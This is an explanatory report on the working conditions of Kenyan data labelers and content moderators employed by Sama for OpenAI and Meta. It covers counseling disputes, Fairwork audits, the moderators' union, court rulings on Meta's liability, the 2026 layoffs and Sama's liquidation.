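The four employees told Perrigo that counseling sessions did not help and were rare because of pressure to be productive. Two said they could only attend group sessions, and one said managers had repeatedly refused requests for individual ones. Sama called it "incorrect" that workers had only group sessions, and said licensed therapists were available at any time. Okinyi attended sessions but said the counselor asked only basic questions, such as how his day had been. Sama's leadership told The Wall Street Journal that it had been unaware of the project's psychological effects.

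In July 2023 four former workers, Mathenge, Okinyi, Kairu and Bill Mulinya, asked Kenya's parliament to investigate OpenAI and Sama, according to Musau (2023) in *Kenyan moderators behind ChatGPT want parliament to probe OpenAI, Sama over exploitation*. They wrote that they had received no psychosocial support, according to ITWeb Africa's *OpenAI responds to Kenya’s ‘toxic work’ petition*. Okinyi and Mathenge had made a weaker claim to reporters, that counseling existed but was inadequate.

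OpenAI said Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. It had understood that workers could get individual counseling and refuse any task without penalty, and that Sama would limit how much explicit material they saw. Markov and colleagues wrote in their paper that counselors vetted all labelers and that labelers knew the risks before they opted in. But the four petitioners said their contracts had not properly described the job, and Mathenge said Sama had transferred him to the project when his work on self-driving cars ended.

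Sama managed the labelers' pay, hours and counseling, so it was in the best position to protect them. But according to The Wall Street Journal, OpenAI's researchers reviewed the texts before sending them to Sama. OpenAI therefore knew how disturbing they were and had good reason to check that the safeguards it was counting on existed. TheWrap reports that OpenAI asked Sama about working conditions and that Sama replied it was leaving content moderation. Sama announced that decision in January 2023, so if OpenAI asked around then, the labelers had stopped working on the project most of a year earlier.

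### Why the contracts ended early

In February 2022 Sama began a separate pilot project for OpenAI, collecting sexual and violent images. It delivered 1,400 images, and OpenAI paid $787.50, or about 56 cents each. Sama said that after the work had begun, OpenAI sent additional instructions that mentioned some illegal categories. Sama said it then stopped the pilot, gave notice on all its other OpenAI projects and dismissed the people who had accepted the request without proper review. OpenAI said it had never wanted illegal images. It blamed a miscommunication and said it had not opened the images in question.

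Four employees said managers gave them another explanation, that Sama was ending the work because of Perrigo's report on its Facebook moderators, which Time had published on February 14. On February 17, Sama's chief executive, Wendy Gonzalez, wrote to senior colleagues that the company would be "winding down the OpenAI work".

The pilot and the bad publicity probably both contributed: the pilot gave Sama a serious reason to drop OpenAI, and the publicity made the decision more urgent. A general wish to protect workers from disturbing material, which Sama's human resources staff also cited, explains the decision less well, because Sama kept moderating Facebook posts for another year under a contract worth $3.9 million, almost twenty times the value of its OpenAI contracts.

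Sama later played down the relationship. In The Standard's *Parliament told to investigate AI firm working conditions*, a spokesperson said the company "did not complete its pilot project with OpenAI". That is true of the image work but omits the text labeling, which lasted about five months.

Sama delivered its last labels in March 2022, eight months early. Most of the labelers moved to other projects and lost the $70 bonus, which had made up 29 percent of a junior labeler's pay before performance bonuses. Others lost their jobs. One labeler recalled Sama telling them it didn't want to expose them to such content again: "We replied that for us, it was a way to provide for our families."

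### Fairwork's assessments of Sama

In early 2023 Sama invited Fairwork to assess its offices in Kenya and Uganda. Cant and colleagues visited three of the offices in April and May and carried out 46 interviews, including some with people they had contacted without Sama's knowledge. Sama had stopped its content moderation by then, so the researchers could not observe work like the OpenAI project.

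Cant and colleagues at first found no clear evidence that Sama met any of Fairwork's five principles, which cover pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. Workers described unpaid overtime, bullying, sexual harassment and a "culture of fear". Many had contracts of one or three months, so a manager could remove someone by not renewing their contract. Sama's senior managers said they hadn't known how common one-month contracts had become. A labeler in Uganda, whom the researchers call Abbo, had worked seven days a week for more than a year, and her daily target had risen from 500 tasks to 800.

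Sama responded with 24 changes, including a raise of up to 15 percent for about 4,000 workers and a limit on working hours. It had already set up an "ethics guild" in 2022 to review new projects before accepting them. Fairwork gave Sama 5 points out of 10.

Two years later, Fairwork lowered the score to 3. It could not confirm seven of the 24 changes, and Sama had not made one-year contracts standard as promised. Conditions had not necessarily worsened, because in 2023 Fairwork gave points for some commitments that Sama had not yet carried out, and in 2025 it required evidence of results. Sama also refused Fairwork access to its offices. Fairwork found the 32 workers it interviewed through unions, other organizations and social media, which may have attracted people with complaints.

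Some conditions at Sama had improved. It paid reliably and on time, unlike Remotasks, and gave workers on fixed-term contracts private health insurance. In August 2025 it raised its minimum monthly salary in Kenya to 30,805 shillings, about $238. This was well above the OpenAI labelers' basic salary in 2021 but slightly less in dollars than they had earned with the bonus for explicit content. Fairwork did not accept the new minimum as a living wage because Sama's calculation left out the cost of feeding dependents.

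Sama had also stopped using its screen-monitoring software in 2023, though Meta's own tools were still tracking Grace's work there in 2026.

Workers still feared losing their jobs if they complained. Sama had adopted a policy that recognized their right to join a union but had not recognized any independent workers' organization. A labeler who joined Sama in 2021, whom Fairwork calls Michael, thought many of his colleagues would welcome a union, but said Sama discouraged them from meeting on their own to discuss problems at work.

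## The Kenyan moderators' union, the court cases and the end of Sama

### Daniel Motaung's dismissal

Sama's Facebook moderators first tried to form a union in 2019. Meta, then called Facebook, had just opened its first content review center in sub-Saharan Africa, in Nairobi, and Sama hired the staff. Daniel Motaung, a South African who needed a job after university, and his fellow moderators wanted better pay and mental health care and threatened to strike. The others backed down after Sama fired Motaung and told them they were expendable, according to Nation's *Facebook, Youtube and TikTok content moderators in Kenya form labour union*.

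Sama said it had dismissed Motaung for bullying and coercing colleagues. But his dismissal letter also said his actions had put Sama's relationship with Facebook at great risk, according to Time's reporting, recounted in *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit* (Vota, 2026). A strike would have endangered that relationship, so the organizing was probably at least part of the reason for his dismissal.

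Time reported on the moderators' conditions in February 2022, and on May 10 Motaung sued Sama and Meta in Nairobi. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta & Sama lawsuit (re poor working conditions & human trafficking, Kenya)* summarizes the claims. Motaung said Sama had advertised roles such as "call centre agents" without mentioning disturbing content, and that recruiting people from other countries this way amounted to forced labor and human trafficking. Sama called the allegations "both inaccurate and disappointing". Its late founder, Leila Janah, had defended its wages by saying paying much more would "distort local labor markets".

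Motaung asked for an independent human rights audit and compensation for current and former moderators. He also wanted outsourced moderators to get the same pay scale and health care as Meta's own employees, which would have removed much of the financial reason for outsourcing the work.

### The 2023 redundancies

On January 10, 2023, Sama announced that it would stop moderating content. About 200 people, roughly 3 percent of its staff, lost their jobs. Sama said that it was shifting its focus to labeling images and video, and that it had consulted employees and followed Kenyan law. It kept its labeling work for Meta. Majorel, an outsourcing firm based in Luxembourg, took over the moderation.

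In March, 43 moderators sued Meta, Sama and Majorel, and others soon joined, bringing the total to about 184. They said the redundancies were a sham to punish them for organizing and for Motaung's lawsuit, and that Meta had told Majorel not to hire anyone from Sama. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya*, none of the Sama moderators who applied to Majorel got an interview. The same account repeats the lawsuit's claim that Sama never issued a redundancy notice, but the court record refers to notices dated January 10 and 18.

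Majorel replied that it chose its own recruits and that other people were qualified too. That is true, but a firm starting a moderation office would normally want at least some experienced people. If Majorel turned away every applicant from Sama, the moderators' explanation is more plausible than chance.

Many of the moderators had come from other countries and feared they would have to leave Kenya if they lost their jobs. Sama argued that they could pursue their claims from abroad.

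### The vote to form a union

On May 1, 2023, moderators met at the Mövenpick Hotel in Nairobi and voted to form a union. The Nation counted 200 people, who together covered 14 African languages. Foxglove, a British group that supports the moderators' lawsuits, gives the number as over 150 in *Looking back at the Nairobi content moderation summit*. The Communication Workers Union of Kenya backed the new union.

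The people at the meeting had worked on Facebook, TikTok, YouTube and ChatGPT through Sama or Majorel. Those who had worked on ChatGPT were labelers, although the press called everyone a moderator. Richard Mathenge, who had led one of Sama's OpenAI teams, told the Nation that the union would help them "bring our voices to the table". That July, he and Mophat Okinyi, another OpenAI labeler, were among the four people who petitioned parliament.

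Motaung, who had returned to Nairobi for the meeting, praised the "decision to register" the union. This was an early step, because a Kenyan union has to register with the state, and an employer must recognize and bargain with it only if a simple majority of eligible employees have joined.

It is unclear whether the African Content Moderators Union ever gained legal status. Neither the Nation nor Foxglove reported that it had registered. Mathenge later made a documentary, *Data Workers Organizing*, about the union's formation in 2023, but "formation" could refer to the vote alone.

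Fairwork's (2025) findings at Sama suggest that the union had not won bargaining rights there more than two years after the vote. Even at the start, moderators made up only a small part of Sama's staff, and they were losing their jobs. To win recognition, the union would probably have had to recruit most of the labelers as well.

*'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) reports on a campaign by the Data Labelers Association, which former Remotasks labelers joined, over low pay for work that includes AI training and sex chatbots. Unlike a union, an association can campaign and support lawsuits without needing an employer's recognition. This suits freelancers on labeling platforms, but it also means no company has to negotiate with them.

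### Whether Meta can be sued as an employer

Kenyan judges have had to consider whether they can hear a case against a foreign company and whether Meta was the moderators' employer. News reports often merge these two questions. So far the courts have allowed the cases against Meta to go ahead, but they have not made a final decision on the second question.

The employment court made three important rulings in 2023, all before any trial. The Court of Appeal reviewed them on September 20, 2024.

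| Date | Employment court's ruling | Court of Appeal's decision |
|---|---|---|
| February 6, 2023 | Meta remains a defendant in Motaung's case | Dismissed Meta's appeal |
| April 20, 2023 | The court can hear the dismissed moderators' claims against Meta | Dismissed Meta's appeal |
| June 2, 2023 | Meta was the moderators' principal employer, and their jobs must continue until the trial | Set aside the orders |

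Kenya Law's *Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others* (2024), the official text of one of the appeal judgments, records the arguments about jurisdiction. Meta said it had no physical or virtual presence in Kenya and that the country's constitution did not apply to it. Mercy Mutemi, the moderators' lawyer, replied that Facebook had millions of Kenyan users, earned money from them and paid Kenya's digital service tax. She cited an Australian case in which judges found that the American company Valve did business in Australia because it had many customers there and earned significant revenue from them. She also pointed out that the alleged violations took place in Nairobi.

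In the February 2023 ruling, as quoted in the appeal judgment, the judge declined to remove Meta from the case. Motaung had not obtained permission to serve court papers on a company abroad, and the judge gave him a chance to fix this. That is narrower than many accounts suggest. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, for example, writes that the court "ruled that Meta could be sued in Kenya". The April ruling dealt with jurisdiction more directly. Its judge, Nduma Nderi, said it did not matter whether the alleged violations had occurred in a physical or virtual space.

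The moderators' greatest success came in June 2023. Nation's *Inside the intriguing fight for Meta content moderation jobs* reports that another judge, Byram Ongaya, ruled that Meta "owned the job" and that Sama was merely its agent and manager. Motaung's lawyers had made a similar argument, pointing out that moderators worked in Facebook's internal systems and that Meta's software tracked their screen time. Meta replied that the moderators had signed contracts with Sama, and Sama agreed that it was the employer.

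Majorel's lawyer also challenged the judge's use of an English case, Cable & Wireless v Muscat. In that case, judges found that a worker supplied through another company had an employment contract with the client. The lawyer said the court didn't need to infer such a contract here, because Sama had already accepted that it was the employer. The trial judge will have to decide whether a signed contract with Sama makes Sama the only employer, or whether Meta's control over the work could make Meta an employer too.

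Ongaya had ordered Meta and Sama to keep the moderators employed until the trial and to provide proper psychiatric care in place of "wellness counselling". He also barred Meta from replacing them through Majorel. The Court of Appeal lifted these orders because he had in effect decided the case before the trial. *Loss and win for Meta and moderators* (Muthoni, 2024) reports that the judges also criticized the lack of a time limit. The moderators can therefore no longer rely on the finding that Meta was the principal employer as a precedent, although they can still try to prove it at trial.

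The moderators have had little success outside the appeals. *Mediation fails between Meta and Kenyan moderators, rights group says* (Obulutsa, Ross and Potter, 2023) reports that the two sides agreed to mediation in August 2023, but it collapsed that October, and Foxglove blamed Meta and Sama. A judge also declined to hold Meta in contempt of court, according to DW's *Kenya*. In February 2026 the employment court postponed another ruling, further delaying the trial when Motaung had already been waiting almost four years.

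Parliament could settle who is liable before the courts do. Supporters of a bill introduced in the Senate in 2024 wanted outsourcing firms, not their clients, to be liable for workers' claims.

### The psychiatric evidence

Motaung's doctors diagnosed him with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), severe depression and anxiety, and his epilepsy returned. *In Nairobi’s Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) describes a moderator it calls Wabe, who had taught science at a university before he joined Sama. After a few weeks of moderating, he began to see his friends' faces in the shadows.

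Such accounts are not medical evidence for the whole group, and Sama's lawyer argued that the moderators had produced only one medical report, about insomnia, when they asked for the June 2023 orders (Kenya Law, *Samasource EPZ Limited t/a Sama v Meta Platforms, Incorporated & 186 others*, 2024).

The evidence has since grown. Serrari Group, a financial website, cites more than 140 diagnoses of PTSD among the moderators. If the figure is right, at least three quarters of the roughly 184 claimants have a diagnosis, and it would be very hard to attribute that to a few unusually vulnerable people. But a diagnosis doesn't establish its cause. To win damages for PTSD, the moderators will need to link it to their work at Sama, and some may have had traumatic experiences before they arrived in Nairobi.

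### Meta's exit and the 2026 layoffs

Sama kept labeling data for Meta while both companies fought the moderators in court. Then Göteborgs-Posten, Svenska Dagbladet and the journalist Naipanoi Lepapa published a joint investigation into Meta's smart glasses, which can record what the wearer sees. According to HapaKenya (2026), they reported that footage from customers around the world went to Sama's labelers in Nairobi, who saw bank card details, pornography and people using the bathroom.

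Meta ended the contract after the investigation. Sama tried and failed to keep the work, and on April 16, 2026, it issued redundancy notices to 1,108 people (Capital FM, *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit*, 2026). Grace's work there ended the same month.

The order of events suggests that the investigation contributed to Meta's decision, but Meta may have had other reasons. WeeTracker's *How Losing One Client Suddenly Collapsed 1000+ Jobs In Kenya’s AI Hub* says Meta had been investing in automated moderation and moving some contracts to cheaper providers. Sama described the change as routine. TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* quotes Annepeace Alwala, who ran Sama's Kenyan operations, as saying that "client programmes evolve".

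In a later claim, 30 former moderators are seeking 3.6 billion shillings, about $28 million, from Meta and Sama (Muthoni, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*). One of them, identified only as MAE, accuses the companies of abuse, intimidation and dismissing people who did not comply.

The new claim comes to about 120 million shillings per person. Majorel's lawyer told the Court of Appeal that the moderators who sued in 2023 wanted 1 million shillings each. That may have been only part of their claim, but it is far less than the more than $8 million each implied by Serrari Group's total of $1.6 billion.

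### Sama's liquidation

Perrigo (2026) reported on November 9, in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*, that Sama was closing down and selling its assets. He had seen a letter the company sent to its creditors.

Liquidation makes it less likely that the moderators will collect money from Sama even if they win. A liquidator sells what a company owns and pays its creditors in an order set by law. Unpaid wages usually get some priority, but damages for psychological injury generally rank with ordinary debts, and a claim that no court has decided is hard to value. The moderators' chances also depend heavily on which company is being liquidated, because they sued the Kenyan subsidiary, Samasource Kenya EPZ Limited, whose assets may be separate from those of its American parent.

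Sama's closure doesn't release Meta or Majorel from the lawsuits, but it makes the dispute over who employed the moderators more important. If Meta persuades the court that Sama was the only employer, the moderators may be left with a judgment against a company that has no money.

### Whether the lawsuits cost Kenya jobs

Sama blamed lawsuits for its closure, which supported a common argument that such lawsuits drive away jobs poor countries need. The jobs were valuable. Vota describes an experiment in which the economists David Atkin and Antoinette Schoar randomly divided 1,115 young people in Nairobi who had applied for Sama's training. Those who received training and a referral to a job at Sama earned 37 percent more a month than the comparison group, and women earned 60 percent more. People who received only the training were no better off after two and a half years.

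This means the benefit came mainly from the job, so losing it could be very costly. Former Sama workers in the study did report higher earnings after leaving, but they left one at a time, and those who found better jobs may have been more likely to leave. As Vota points out, nobody has measured what happens when 1,108 people with the same skills look for work in the same city at once.

The timing suggests that lawsuits alone did not drive Meta out. Meta kept buying labels from Sama for almost four years after Motaung sued, and when Sama stopped moderating Facebook, Majorel hired new moderators in Nairobi. Sama's dependence on Meta better explains the size of the layoffs, because Sama had no other client with enough work for the same people. Legal costs may still have helped put Sama out of business after it lost its most important contract.

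Workers' advocates hold Meta responsible. The Oversight Lab, a Kenyan group led by Mutemi, published a statement in November titled *How Kenya Is Paying for Meta's Unlawful Behaviour*. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that the group wants compensation for workers, investigations of the companies and tighter regulation of outsourcing. The group argues that the present system leaves workers to seek redress from a contractor while the client benefits from their labor. *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour* (Nabiswa) reports that more than 100 former workers are also seeking accountability for their working conditions.

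This is a good reply to the claim that workers should put up with harm to keep their jobs, but clients may still go elsewhere. Tech-ish reported that Meta's moderation work moved from Nairobi to Accra, Ghana, through the French outsourcing company Teleperformance. If Kenya alone enforces stricter rules, its workers may lose jobs to countries that don't.

Suing an outsourcing company in its home country could reduce that risk, because the court might still have jurisdiction if the company moved the work. In September 2026 the French trade union CGT and two Kenyan groups sent Teleperformance a formal notice about its Kenyan subsidiary. allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) quotes Mutemi as saying that the subsidiary hired foreigners while telling immigration officials they had come for training, and that workers without proper papers were afraid to complain. Anthony Kimani of the Data Labelers Association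 described intense surveillance, anti-union practices and a lack of psychological support. Teleperformance did not respond to the reporter's request for comment. The groups can sue it in France if it does not enter mediation within three months of the notice, a deadline that falls in December.
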